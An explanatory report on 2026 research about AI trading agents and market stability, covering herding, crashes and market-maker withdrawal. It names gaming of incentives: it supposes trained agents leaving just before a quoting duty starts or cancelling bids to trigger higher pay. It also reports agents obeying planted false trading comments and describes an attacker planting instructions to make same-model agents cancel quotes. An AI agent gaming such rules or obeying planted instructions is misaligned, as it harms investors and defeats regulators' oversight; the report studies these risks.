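Models from different families bargain differently. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good through a simple order book. Each trader knew only their own limit, the most they could pay or the least they could accept. Together, the limits implied six trades a round at $2.00. Over five rounds, Smith's human traders came close to this price, though no one had told them what it was.

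Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models. In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
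| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

All three models did worse than people, and only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. The models differed most in their willingness to accept someone else's price. Gemini agents typically accepted when the spread was about $0.50. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the spread was almost zero, improving their own quotes one cent at a time. Many rounds ended before these agents had traded.

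Every trader in a given market ran on the same model, so a shared habit could nearly stop trading. The GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, even though there was no bad news, copying or fall in price. Buyers and sellers kept quoting, but neither side would accept the other's price.

The comparison with people is limited because the human figures come from one session and the models had at most 300 turns per round. With more turns, GPT-5.4 might have completed more trades. The study also didn't mix models in one market, so it can't show whether differences between them would help.

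### Accurate and false information

More capable models may act more alike, but Ross and colleagues found that similar behaviour need not destabilise a market. They simulated trading in one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds, and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Some traders placed random orders and the rest used a language model. The researchers gradually raised the language models' share of the market from zero to 100%.

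As that share rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. With no random traders left, the average error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value.

This was an easy test, because the agents received an estimate of the true value and the random traders received no information. Still, it shows why correlation alone is a poor measure of danger. If every agent correctly values a $100 stock at $120, the price reaches $120 sooner when they all buy.

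In another set of simulations, the agents made prices less accurate when they all received the same false information. Each round, every agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The agents all sold when they should have bought, whereas random traders' mistakes partly cancelled out.

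With neutral comments, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards its true value. With false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Because the comments included an instruction, the experiment partly measured obedience. Ordinary pessimistic news might have a weaker effect.

Ross and colleagues also didn't test whether a market of several highly correlated models does worse than one of several less correlated models, which is what their title suggests. They measured correlation between different models, but each simulated market contained only one model.

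### One headline and 400 sellers

Wang and Saxena studied how many agents must react the same way to cause a crash. They gave three models 108 market situations in which the agent owned 300 shares. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those situations, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They sold all or nearly all of their shares in one order.

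When prices fell without a headline, the models reacted quite differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped by 6% in five minutes and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a drop if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. Seeing the same news therefore made the models act alike much more than seeing the same price did.

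Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a one-hour simulated market for an asset worth $100. Other traders bought whenever the price dropped below that value. The headline alone would have lowered the price by 0.1%. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

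The agents' decisions were already staggered in these runs. Each agent acted once every 240 seconds, starting at a different point in that cycle. With 400 agents, nearly all of their 120,000 shares therefore reached the market within four minutes, at almost 500 a second. The traders who bought below $100 wanted to buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below that level, so they would absorb 500 a second only once the price was about $6 too low. The average low was deeper, at 9.6%, partly because each agent sold its whole holding at once.

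Giving each agent its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds spread the sales over a longer time. The table compares this with other changes, based on DeepSeek's behavior except where the models are mixed.

| Setting | Runs that crash, 200 agents | Runs that crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same 240-second cycle, staggered starts | 92% | 100% |
| Different cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
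| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |

Giving agents different cycles was the only change that prevented most crashes with 400 agents, but with 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed. The different timing let the market absorb more sellers, but the agents still reacted to the headline in the same way.

Mixing models helps only if some of them respond differently to the event. It made almost no difference after the headline, because all three models usually sold. It helped more in a simulated crash like that of 2010, where the price fell for a different reason. The price fell by 9.2% without agents, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and by 12.8% with 400 agents split between the three models.

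The personalities, such as a retiree or a momentum trader, made the headline less dangerous for small groups of agents. But they also introduced agents that sold when prices fell, even on Luna, which otherwise did not react to price changes.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the market. Wang and Saxena modelled something like a thinly traded stock, in which selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. When they made the market five times as deep, it took about five times as many agents to make a crash almost certain. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing settings, but they don't predict how often a real stock would crash.

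### Agents with real money

Barton and colleagues provide a rare record of agents that run on the same model, Qwen, trading with their owners' money. For 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins (crypto tokens whose value rests mostly on popularity). On March 1, 1,544 of the agents bought the same token within one hour.

The accounts' holdings also became more alike. Of the tokens held by at least one account in a pair, the average share held by both rose from 30% to 47%. This overlap could have grown without the agents' reasoning becoming more similar, because the game periodically eliminated the weakest token and left fewer to choose from.

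The researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The accounts made about 100 trades every ten minutes on average, spread across the 12 tokens, so ordinary bursts of activity would have produced some of these cascades. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling, so even thousands of agents running on the same model rarely all traded in the same direction.

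Their owners' choices probably helped make the agents act differently from one another. Each owner set controls for risk, trade size and trading frequency, and could add written instructions. In a later system that Barton and colleagues also studied, the risk setting strongly affected how much the agents borrowed. If many owners leave such controls at the same setting, their agents will share a risk rule that no owner deliberately chose.

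### Investors and market makers

A market maker's agent that does nothing has withdrawn, whereas an investor's agent that does nothing leaves the market unchanged. Luna made Wang and Saxena's simulated crash no worse when it ignored a falling price, but a market maker that reacted to a fall by declining to trade would leave sellers with one fewer buyer. If several agents withdrew together, correlations between buy and sell orders could miss the similarity, because absent agents place no orders to compare.

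The simulated markets also had guaranteed buyers, who may disappear in a real fall. Ross and colleagues included a market maker that always quoted a 0.5% spread and could not leave. In Wang and Saxena's market, a group of traders kept buying whenever the price was too low. Both simulations had only one asset, so they can't show whether agents would support a single falling stock but sell when many fell together, as the Paris banks did. The experiments with live recommendations and simulated accounts covered many stocks, but their trades didn't move prices.

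The simulated investors started with the same holdings, but a market maker's holdings depend on which customers have traded with it. One firm may own too many shares while another owes some, so two copies of the same model could trade in opposite directions. In a market-wide fall, these differences would shrink as most firms bought from the same wave of sellers.

Electronic market makers already share three of the four sources of similarity. They watch the same order books, try to earn the spread without building up large holdings, and work under similar limits on risk. Conventional market makers in Toronto were already scaling back together in 2006. The fourth source, a shared model, would be new, but its effect may be small while most trading firms build their own. Ross and colleagues found similarity between rival companies' models, but those were general language models, so the finding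 may not apply to price-forecasting systems that each firm trains for itself.

The Paris and Nasdaq data combine the trades of many firms, so they can't give a correlation between individual market makers' orders to compare with these experiments. Without that figure, we can't tell how much more alike a shared model would make market makers. If the orders of five market makers already have a correlation of 0.9, the five are equivalent to about 1.1 independent firms, and moving them all to one model could hardly make them more alike. If the correlation is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.3, and a shared model could remove most of their remaining independence.

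## When would AI market makers leave at the same moment?

AI market makers would probably leave together if a market-wide fall pushed them all past similar risk limits within a few minutes, because their agreements would rarely stop them. Similar limits seem more dangerous than a shared AI model, although the two are hard to separate when a model sets its own limits. Research from late 2026 shows how a gradual withdrawal can become sudden, but the market makers in that research have no duty to quote.

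### Four premises

The argument that AI agents would abandon sellers together needs four things to be true:

1. A market maker does better by leaving a market-wide fall than by buying through it.
2. Its duty to quote lets it leave at that time.
3. AI market makers detect the fall from similar signals, so they leave within moments of each other.
4. Nobody else buys enough to replace them.

If firms would be better off leaving and their duty allows it, similar signals would make them all leave at once. Other buyers could still buy from the sellers. That would also make leaving less attractive, because the price would not fall as far.

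Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Bank's *Speeches* page lists Hall's talk "Principals and Agents", given at a workshop on quantitative finance on November 11, 2026. A year earlier, Hall had told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

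Hall's colleague Breeden raised a similar concern in June 2026, saying that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The committee returned to the subject in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The danger is plausible, but these warnings don't show how likely it is.

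### What a firm saves by leaving

The Paris prices only partly support the idea that market makers save money by leaving. Suppose a firm buys equal amounts all the way down a steady fall and sells everything at the end of the recovery. In an average market-wide fall, it buys at about 1.06% below the starting price and sells at 1.33% below, losing about €2,750 on €1 million of shares. In an average single-stock fall, it buys at 0.71% below and sells at 1.08% below, losing about €3,750. The firm therefore loses slightly less per euro of shares in market-wide falls, which the banks' market makers avoided, than in single-stock falls.

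The timing of purchases mattered more. A firm that bought at the start of a market-wide fall had lost 1.33% by the end of the recovery, while one that bought at the low had gained 0.78%. An agent with good forecasts would therefore leave early and return near the low. If several agents recognised the low from similar signals, they might also return together.

These averages come from only two mornings, and they leave out risk. A firm that buys 14 falling stocks can lose on all of them at once and reach its limits before prices rebound. Firms that already hold a lot or have little spare capital therefore have the strongest reason to leave. A firm with plenty of capital has a reason to stay, at least for the later part of the fall.

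### A market that continues its own falls

Aldridge gives a more exact account of when market makers stop earning money. The model's market runs on a pool, a program common on crypto exchanges that holds two assets and sets the price from the ratio between them. A purchase worth 1% of the pool's reserve moves the price by about 2%. Trading takes place in rounds, and the return in round t is:

r(t) = β × D(t − 1) + η(t)

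D is +1 if the price rose in the previous round and −1 if it fell. The news, η, is random, with a typical size of s. The feedback, β, equals λ × (h − α), where h is the amount traded by trend followers, who trade in the direction of the last price move, α is the amount traded by people who bet against that move, and λ is the effect of an order on the price. A fall pushes the price down again in the next round if trend followers trade more than those betting against them (β > 0), and back up if they trade less (β < 0).

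Suppose β and s are both 1%. After a fall, the next return is −1% plus the news, so the price falls again unless the news adds more than 1%. If the news is normally distributed, another fall follows 84% of the time, and a run of falls lasts an average of 1/0.16, or 6.3, rounds. If β is −1% instead, the next return is +1% plus the news, so another fall follows only 16% of the time and the average run lasts 1.2 rounds.

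The two markets differ only in the order of their returns. Rises and falls are equally common, so half of all rounds begin with a 1% push upwards and half with a 1% push downwards, whichever sign β has. The variance of returns is s² + β² in both markets, so they are equally volatile. They also have the same frequency of large losses and the same trading volume.

Any agent that withdraws when volatility passes a threshold would leave both markets equally often, even though a fall in the second market usually reverses in the next round and a buyer would do well to stay.

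The difference between 6.3 and 1.2 rounds depends on strong feedback and on counting every falling round as stress. In another of Aldridge's examples, β is 0.8 times s, and a round counts as stress only if the fall is larger than s. The runs then average 1.7 and 1.04 rounds.

A regulator or a trading agent can detect the feedback by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. When β is as large as s, 42 rounds are enough to identify its sign with at most a 1% chance of error. When β is a tenth of s, Aldridge's test could need about 4,100 rounds, or eight trading days in Paris at one round per minute. An agent could therefore detect strong feedback during a fall, but would not detect weak feedback until long afterwards.

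### Why Aldridge's market makers leave at once

Aldridge next adds "riders", traders who follow the trend only because it is profitable. They open a position in the direction of the last move and close it one round later. Betting against the trend always loses money in this model, because the trend followers' orders are predictable and nobody trades on what the asset is worth.

Market-making firms can take the other side of the trend followers' orders because they earn a spread for doing so. They hold each position for one round and then close it. Their expected profit per unit is:

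profit = φ − λ × h × q

Here φ is the spread and q is the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction. In Aldridge's example, λ is 1, h is 0.3 and φ is 0.2, so the firms break even when q is two thirds.

Riders raise q by pushing the price further just after it changes direction, and market makers lower q by absorbing orders. The value of q depends on riders' capital minus the orders that market makers absorb, and it is exactly two thirds when this difference is 0.21.

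When every market maker is present, the firms absorb 0.30, so riders' capital can grow to 0.51 before market making loses money. Beyond that point, each departure raises q and increases the losses of the firms that remain, so they all leave. No firm then absorbs orders, and one that returned alone would lose money until riders' capital fell below 0.21. The table applies Aldridge's formulas to three amounts of capital.

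| Riders' capital | Market maker's profit if all stay, as a share of the spread | Profit if all have left and one returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +18% | +3% |
| 0.35 | +5% | −3% |
| 0.60 | −2% | −6% |

In the middle row, staying is profitable if everyone stays and returning is unprofitable if everyone has left, so the market can remain in either condition, depending on its history. In Aldridge's simulation of firms that adjust gradually to their profits, market makers left when riders' capital reached about 0.6 and returned when it dropped to about 0.1. They left and returned later than the thresholds because they learned slowly when profits were close to zero.

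The market makers leave suddenly, but in this example their departure does only modest damage, lengthening the average run of falling rounds from 3.0 to 3.4. Market makers in the model can soften only the start of a fall, because after that the shares they sell from the previous round cancel out the shares they buy in the current one. Real market makers that held their purchases for longer could soften more of the fall, so their departure could do more harm.

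### The effect of a rebate, and of a duty

A rebate for supplying liquidity adds to φ, so market makers tolerate more trend-following before they leave. Raising φ from 0.200 to 0.205 would lift the exit threshold from 0.51 to about 0.62 and the return threshold from 0.21 to about 0.32. If φ were above roughly 0.217, they would never leave, because q cannot exceed 0.72 in the example.

Small rebates work so well here because each position lasts one round and its expected loss is close to the spread. In Paris, a firm that bought at the start of an average market-wide fall had lost 2.11% by the bottom, nearly 1,000 times the highest rebate. Aldridge's result therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

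The model's market makers carry no duty. Suppose we add a binding rule that keeps half of them in place, so that half always absorbs 0.15. The other half still leave when riders' capital reaches 0.51, but they come back sooner, because they can profitably return once it drops below 0.36 instead of 0.21. The average run of falls lengthens to 3.2 rounds, compared with 3.4 without the rule.

Several other assumptions limit what the model can show about a crash. The market makers are identical, are indifferent to risk and have no capital limits. Volatility is constant, and the trigger is a build-up of trend-following money instead of a sudden fall. There is only one asset, so the model can't explain why a firm would support one falling stock but abandon many.

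Crypto data also show little sign of the feedback that the model depends on. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), a companion study, used hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Aldridge reports that price moves in one hour had no reliable tendency to continue or reverse in the next. Hours with losses above 2% clustered slightly, but Aldridge attributes this to volatile periods, which the model leaves out. Feedback could still be strong over seconds or during a crash, where hourly averages would miss it.

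### When a quoting duty would hold an agent back

The duties in Paris and in EU law allow enough absence to cover most sudden falls, but an agent's remaining allowance depends on the time of day and how much it has already used. Suppose two agents work under the Paris rules of 2013, which allowed 25.5 minutes of absence a day. By 11 a.m., one has used three minutes and the other has used 24. If a ten-minute fall begins, the first can miss all of it, while the second must keep quotes in the book for at least 8.5 minutes. Some agents would therefore be unable to leave for the whole fall because they had already used too much of their allowance.

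Agents running on the same model might have similar histories. They would tend to skip the same choppy minutes in the morning and so begin the fall with the same allowance left. They would also place a similar value on saving a minute for later, so an expected loss that made one leave would make the others leave too.

AI market makers could also leave together once they have met their quoting requirement for the day. In Paris, an agent that had quoted since the opening would satisfy the 95% rule by 5:04:30 p.m. and could then stay out until the close. Under the EU minimum of 50%, it could leave at 1:15 p.m. on the same timetable, unless the exchange demands more. Every agent that had quoted since the opening would be free to stop at the same time, even if no two used the same model.

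New York's broader duty to help keep trading orderly could keep AI agents in the market longer. But orderly trading is hard to define in code, and a firm's automatic loss limit may stop its agent from trading first.

### One threshold or many

Aldridge's market makers leave together partly because they are identical. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, gave each market maker its own breaking point. They began with 66 crash-like events between 2020 and 2024 in Bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts that track Bitcoin's price and never expire. They then simulated an order book with 100 traders: market makers, trend followers, traders who buy after deep falls and traders who act at random.

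A language model, Mistral-7B, helped set how the simulated traders behaved but made no trades. The researchers showed it data from the real crashes and asked how each type of trader would behave. They discarded invalid answers and turned the rest into ranges from which each simulated trader drew its settings. A market maker cancelled its quotes and stopped trading when recent volatility passed the threshold it had drawn, so the market makers left one after another as volatility rose.

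A crash, defined as a price drop of at least 1.93% in one second, occurred in 88 of 500 runs (17.6%). Crashes occurred in 15.2% of runs with settings taken from earlier research and in 0.8% of runs with settings drawn from broad random ranges. The traders' settings clearly mattered, but many of them changed at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the market makers' thresholds.

The simulated crashes were also much less extreme than the real ones. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are, was 29 in the simulation and 8,582 in the real crash data. Part of the gap arises because the simulated figure includes runs without a crash. But Pham and colleagues point out that their simulated traders acted independently, which made a large simultaneous withdrawal unlikely. They name such withdrawals as a cause of the most extreme real price moves.

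A small example shows why the spread of thresholds matters. Suppose two markets each have five market makers and a volatility index that stands at 10 on a calm day. Each market maker leaves when its market's index passes its threshold, and each departure adds one point to that index. The thresholds are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 in the first market and 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5 and 31 in the second, so the average is 30 in both.

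| Index after bad news, before anyone leaves | Market makers left, spread-out thresholds | Market makers left, clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 5 |
| 26 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 34 | 1 | 0 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 |

In the market with spread-out thresholds, when the news takes the index to 30, three firms leave and the index rises to 33. The fourth firm stays because its threshold is 35. In the clustered market, news that takes the index to just above 29 makes one firm leave. That departure lifts the index above 30, so two more firms leave, and their departures make the last two leave.

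AI agents can leave together even if their thresholds differ, because each departure adds volatility that can trigger the next. The withdrawal is sudden when this added volatility is larger than the gap between neighbouring thresholds, and gradual when it is smaller.

The drawback of spreading out the thresholds is that one or two of the five firms leave during moderate shocks, while the clustered market keeps all five. An exchange that looked only at moderate falls would conclude that the clustered market was safer.

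Several ordinary choices by firms could give their AI agents similar thresholds for leaving the market. Firms might measure volatility with the same formula, train on the same few crashes, or accept a vendor's default settings. They might also set the same penalty for absence in the training reward, which would make leaving worthwhile at the same expected loss for every agent, although the agents' estimates of that loss may differ.

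### Shared risk rules and shared models

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used a simulation to test whether AI agents sell together because they share models or because they share risk rules. The agents manage ordinary clients' savings in 20 large US stocks. In the baseline, they hold 5% of the market, and 80.5% of them use one provider's model.

The agents' models recommend which stocks to own, and separate code then checks every client's risk daily. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises too far. Under another rule, 30% of them halve a client's holdings once those holdings have fallen more than 15% from their peak. Kohli used programmed agents instead of real language models, but used measurements from real models to set how similar the agents' recommendations were.

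The agents' opinions were so similar that together they were equivalent to about two independent investors. Yet dividing the agents equally among ten providers did not reduce market-wide selling. The table shows how each change affected the worst five-day market falls that the agents caused.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
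| Cap the agents' trading when they trade too much together | −35% |
| Give the agents different risk settings | −52% |
| Different settings, slower trades and the cap | −63% |

Shared opinions mostly moved money between stocks, because an agent that liked one company sold another to pay for it. The risk rules made agents sell everything at once. The cap, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, limits the agents to 10% of normal daily volume once their combined orders pass 20%. It took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% with different settings and slower trades in place.

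The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When every agent reacted to volatility, giving them different settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while slowing trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent reacted to losses, slowing trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, and different settings had no reliable effect. Clients' portfolios already differed in risk, so they reached the loss limit at different times even with identical settings.

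The finding that shared models did not matter depends partly on how Kohli built the agents. The models chose stocks but not when to cut risk, so changing the provider could not change the risk rules. A learned market maker may set its own rule for when to leave. Two firms that used the same model would then also share a risk rule, and using different models could make them less likely to leave at the same moment.

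Model diversity also made the fall smaller in Kohli's simulation when false information reached only one provider's agents. The fall was 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the fall was about 1.2% to 1.3% however many providers there were.

This helps explain why other researchers recommend using different models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an attacker who plants an instruction or corrupts a data feed to make every market-making agent on the same model cancel its quotes at once. The attacker would wait until markets were under stress, when the damage would be greatest. Using different models could prevent a planted instruction that works on only one of them from affecting every agent. It offers less protection against a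 corrupted price feed that every firm uses.

Kohli's agents are investors, so the 63% figure doesn't apply to market makers. The result for volatility rules applies best, since market makers also watch common measures of volatility and one firm's withdrawal can lead to another's. The result for slower trading applies only in part, because a market maker can't spread its response to a ten-minute fall over five days, although it could shrink its bid in steps. A cap on trading could restrain a firm that was selling into the fall, but it can't make a firm that has withdrawn post a bid.

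### Agents that learn to stay

Similar agents could all support a falling market instead. In Paris, prices overshot more in market-wide falls than in single-stock falls, so an agent trained on such episodes might learn that buying near the low is profitable. If five firms used that agent, they would all buy near the low and might end the fall sooner.

If AI market makers made similar decisions because they shared a model, they would be more likely to all stay in a market-wide fall, but also more likely to all leave. Suppose each of five agents has an 80% chance of staying. On average four stay, whether their decisions are independent or identical. If they decide independently, all five stay in 33% of falls and all five leave in about one in 3,000. If their decisions are identical, all five stay in 80% of falls and all five leave in the other 20%.

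The outcome may depend on how the agents start out. Aldridge simulated learning among the riders, who earn more when others also follow the trend. The share riding fell to 0.9% when it started at 15%, but rose to 98% when it started at 40%. Market makers in the model also earn more when the others stay, so they could learn to stay if trained alongside agents that keep buying, or to leave if trained alongside agents that leave.

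A firm would have trouble proving in advance which lesson its agent had learned. An agent may have bought through every simulated crash because it expected the other agents to buy too, and it could behave differently when they do not. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents may learn to predict people while people remain unable to predict the agents. If so, a record of staying in the market during past falls would be weaker evidence about an agent than about a human trader, because others can at least discuss the human's reasons.

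### Who else would buy?

Slow traders bought throughout both market-wide falls in Paris, which counts against the most alarming version of the argument. They did not buy enough to keep prices from overshooting, but they probably prevented something worse. In May 2010, by contrast, some sellers found only stub quotes.

The simulations can't show how many buyers would appear, because their designers decided that in advance. Aldridge's model leaves out traders who buy because the price is low. Pham and colleagues included them, and these traders produced the recoveries. Kohli represented all other investors with a formula for how far prices move when the agents trade.

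AI could also change how the slow traders behave. Some of them were ordinary investors who could choose to buy while prices were falling. If such investors let agents like Kohli's manage their savings, a rise in volatility could make them sell instead of buy.

Kohli replayed seven past periods of market stress to measure this effect. In the crash of 2020, the stocks lost 39.7% without the agents. When agents managed 10% of the market, the stocks lost another 8.6 percentage points. With different risk settings, slower trades and the cap, the extra loss was 2.5 points. The agents did not deepen the final losses in the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they had sold early and bought back before the low.

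Those agents check their risk once a day, so they would not have sold during a fall as short as the ones in Paris. They would not have bought either, unless a client had asked for a purchase in those few minutes. Agents that checked risk every minute could start selling during the fall, while market makers with similar volatility limits were cancelling their bids.

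## What would keep buyers in the market when many assets fall?

The most promising remedy is to pay firms to accept a duty to buy a limited amount during market-wide falls, backed by capital they keep free on ordinary days. The evidence for this is indirect, because most studies of duties and pay cover normal trading. Halts give buyers time and batch auctions protect them from faster rivals, but neither gives anyone a reason to hold falling shares. Controls that stop faulty AI agents could make a fall worse, because a stopped agent no longer quotes prices.

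### Counting the minutes that matter

A duty that averages presence over the day lets a firm skip the worst minutes. An exchange could instead weight each minute by the amount of selling in it:

Σ w(t) × x(t) ≥ p

Here x(t) is 1 if the firm quotes in minute t and 0 if it doesn't, w(t) is that minute's share of the day's selling, and p is the required presence. The average fall in Paris lasted 1.87% of the day but accounted for about 21% of the day's selling. If p were 95%, a firm that missed the whole fall would miss about four times the 5% it is allowed. It could miss only about a quarter of the fall, or just over two minutes.

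The rule would also need a condition on price, or a bid far below the market would satisfy it. Even a bid near the best price can follow the market down without buying much, so a stronger duty would require purchases, up to a cap. Net selling in Paris averaged about €1.3 million per fall, so five firms sharing it equally would each buy €260,000 of a stock. If 14 stocks fell together, each firm would buy about €3.6 million and could then stop. A firm that bought all of this at the start of an average market-wide fall would be down about €77,000 at the low. Firms can plan for a loss of that size more easily than for an unlimited duty to buy.

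If a duty begins when volatility passes a published level, an agent has a reason to leave the market just before that point. A trained agent could learn to do this by trial and error. The exchange could avoid this by identifying falls after the close, as Bellia and colleagues did, and scoring firms over the whole of each fall. The agent would then have to keep quoting whenever a fall seemed possible.

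EU law has not moved in this direction. ESMA reviewed the rules on algorithmic trading in 2021, found no fundamental problem and mostly proposed simplifications. The 2024 revision of MiFID II, Directive (EU) 2024/790, changed the rules on trading halts but did not raise the 50% minimum presence.

### What staying would cost

Suppose a market maker buys €1 million of a stock at the start of a 1.35% fall, the Paris average. At the low, the market maker is down €13,500. A rebate of 0.20 basis points on the purchase is €20, so the loss is 675 times the rebate.

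However, the firm doesn't have to buy everything at the start or sell at the low. The table shows the rebate that would cover its loss under different assumptions, using the average Paris price changes.

| How the firm trades €1 million of shares | Loss | Rebate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at the start of an average fall, sells at the low | €13,500 | 135 basis points |
| Buys at the start of a market-wide fall, sells after the recovery | €13,300 | 133 basis points |
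| Buys steadily through a market-wide fall, sells after the recovery | €2,750 | 27.5 basis points |

Even the lowest of these rebates is about 138 times the one Paris paid. But the exchange would have to pay it only in market-wide falls, and Paris had 27 of those in 2013, counting each stock separately. If market makers had bought €1.3 million of shares in each, they would have bought about €35 million in total and lost about €97,000. The researchers estimate market makers' gross trading profits for the year at €19 million.

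The larger cost is the risk of a much worse fall. Buying €18 million of shares across 14 stocks with a 10% margin ties up €1.8 million of capital, which a further 10% drop in prices would wipe out. If the firms' investors expect a return of 10% a year on that capital, the cost rises by €180,000 to roughly €277,000. The estimate also leaves out the extra sellers that a guaranteed buyer would probably attract, especially those with bad news.

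How the exchange pays market makers also matters. If it pays a bonus on every share bought, an agent could buy through its bid, collect the bonus and sell seconds later with a market order. Paying only for net purchases that the firm still holds 30 minutes later would prevent this. If higher pay begins only when the exchange declares stress, an agent might learn to cancel its bids in a mild fall, let volatility rise and return once the higher rate applies. A fixed annual fee would remove that incentive if the exchange took it back from firms that left.

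Bessembinder and colleagues provide the best evidence that such contracts work, but it covers only ordinary trading. In New York's less active stocks, market makers had a stricter duty and a higher rebate, $0.0035 a share instead of $0.0030. Trading costs were lower, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the duty or the rebate was responsible. They also repeated the test at cutoffs of 500,000 and 1.5 million shares a day, where the contract doesn't change, and found no significant effect.

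They attribute the improvement partly to strategic complementarity, which means that one firm's activity makes the same activity more profitable for others. If the designated market maker reliably posts a bid, other firms can buy more freely because they know where they can resell. But in a market-wide fall, those firms might all sell their unwanted shares to the designated market maker, which would then reach its cap sooner.

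### Who would pay, and who would quit

Exchanges have little reason to pay for strict market-making duties. Most of the benefit that Bessembinder and colleagues measured appeared on other exchanges trading the same stocks, and the New York Stock Exchange lost market share while the stricter contract applied. An exchange that raised its fees to pay for duties during market stress could lose customers to rivals, whose traders would get the steadier prices without paying the higher fees. A small charge on trades at every venue would avoid this, but a regulator would have to impose it.

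Companies could pay for market making in their own shares. Some already do in Paris, Amsterdam, Stockholm, Oslo and Milan, under contracts that cap the spread. In Stockholm, companies paid an average of only about $3,000 a month. If the companies behind all 37 Paris stocks each paid that much, they would raise $1.3 million a year, several times the rough cost above. But the Stockholm fees paid for narrower spreads, and a promise to buy in a crash would cost more.

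Without new money, a stricter duty may leave the market with fewer obligated firms. A firm signs only if the privileges are worth more than the expected losses and the capital it must set aside. Suppose the privileges are worth €100,000 a year to each of five firms. If they split the €277,000 equally, each pays about €55,000, so all five sign. If the exchange doubles the amount they must buy, the cost rises to €111,000 each, which is more than the privileges are worth. Once one firm leaves, the cost to each of the other four rises to €139,000 if they have to cover its share.

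The firms that leave can keep trading as voluntary liquidity providers and withdraw whenever they like. In the EU, a firm can avoid having to sign an agreement by making markets for slightly less than half of trading hours. AI could make it easier to stay below that threshold, since an agent can choose the most profitable hours and keep an exact count.

A strict, predictable duty can also attract the traders a market maker most wants to avoid. Many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their phones during the 1987 crash, so in 1988 Nasdaq required dealers to accept small orders automatically at their posted prices. Day traders known as "SOES bandits", after the Small Order Execution System, learned to trade against dealers who were slow to update their quotes. AI traders could find outdated quotes faster than the bandits did.

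### Capital for market-wide falls

A duty to buy does little if a market maker has already reached its limits. A regulator could require market makers to keep some capital unused on ordinary days and let them draw on it when many stocks fall.

The firm in the earlier example, with €10 million of capital and a 10% margin requirement, had to sell €18 million of shares when it used all of its capital and 14 stocks fell by 2%. If it instead keeps €2 million in reserve and holds only €80 million of shares, the same fall costs it €1.6 million. Its remaining €8.4 million of capital can support €84 million of shares. Its holdings are now worth €78.4 million, so it can buy another €5.6 million. If lenders also raise the margin to 12.5%, it has to sell €11.2 million, compared with €34 million without the reserve.

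The cost is a fifth of the firm's capacity on every ordinary day. The firm would probably recover some of that through wider spreads.

UK government bonds (gilts) provide some evidence that reserves help. In autumn 2022, funds that pension schemes use to hedge their liabilities had to sell gilts as prices fell. Regulators then required the funds to hold larger liquidity buffers. When war in the Middle East pushed up ten-year gilt yields by 0.74 percentage points in early 2026, these funds held up, according to the Bank of England. But hedge funds cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%, and their selling amplified the price moves. The two groups have different businesses, so the buffers may not explain the whole difference. Buffers can also keep a fund from having to sell without requiring it to buy.

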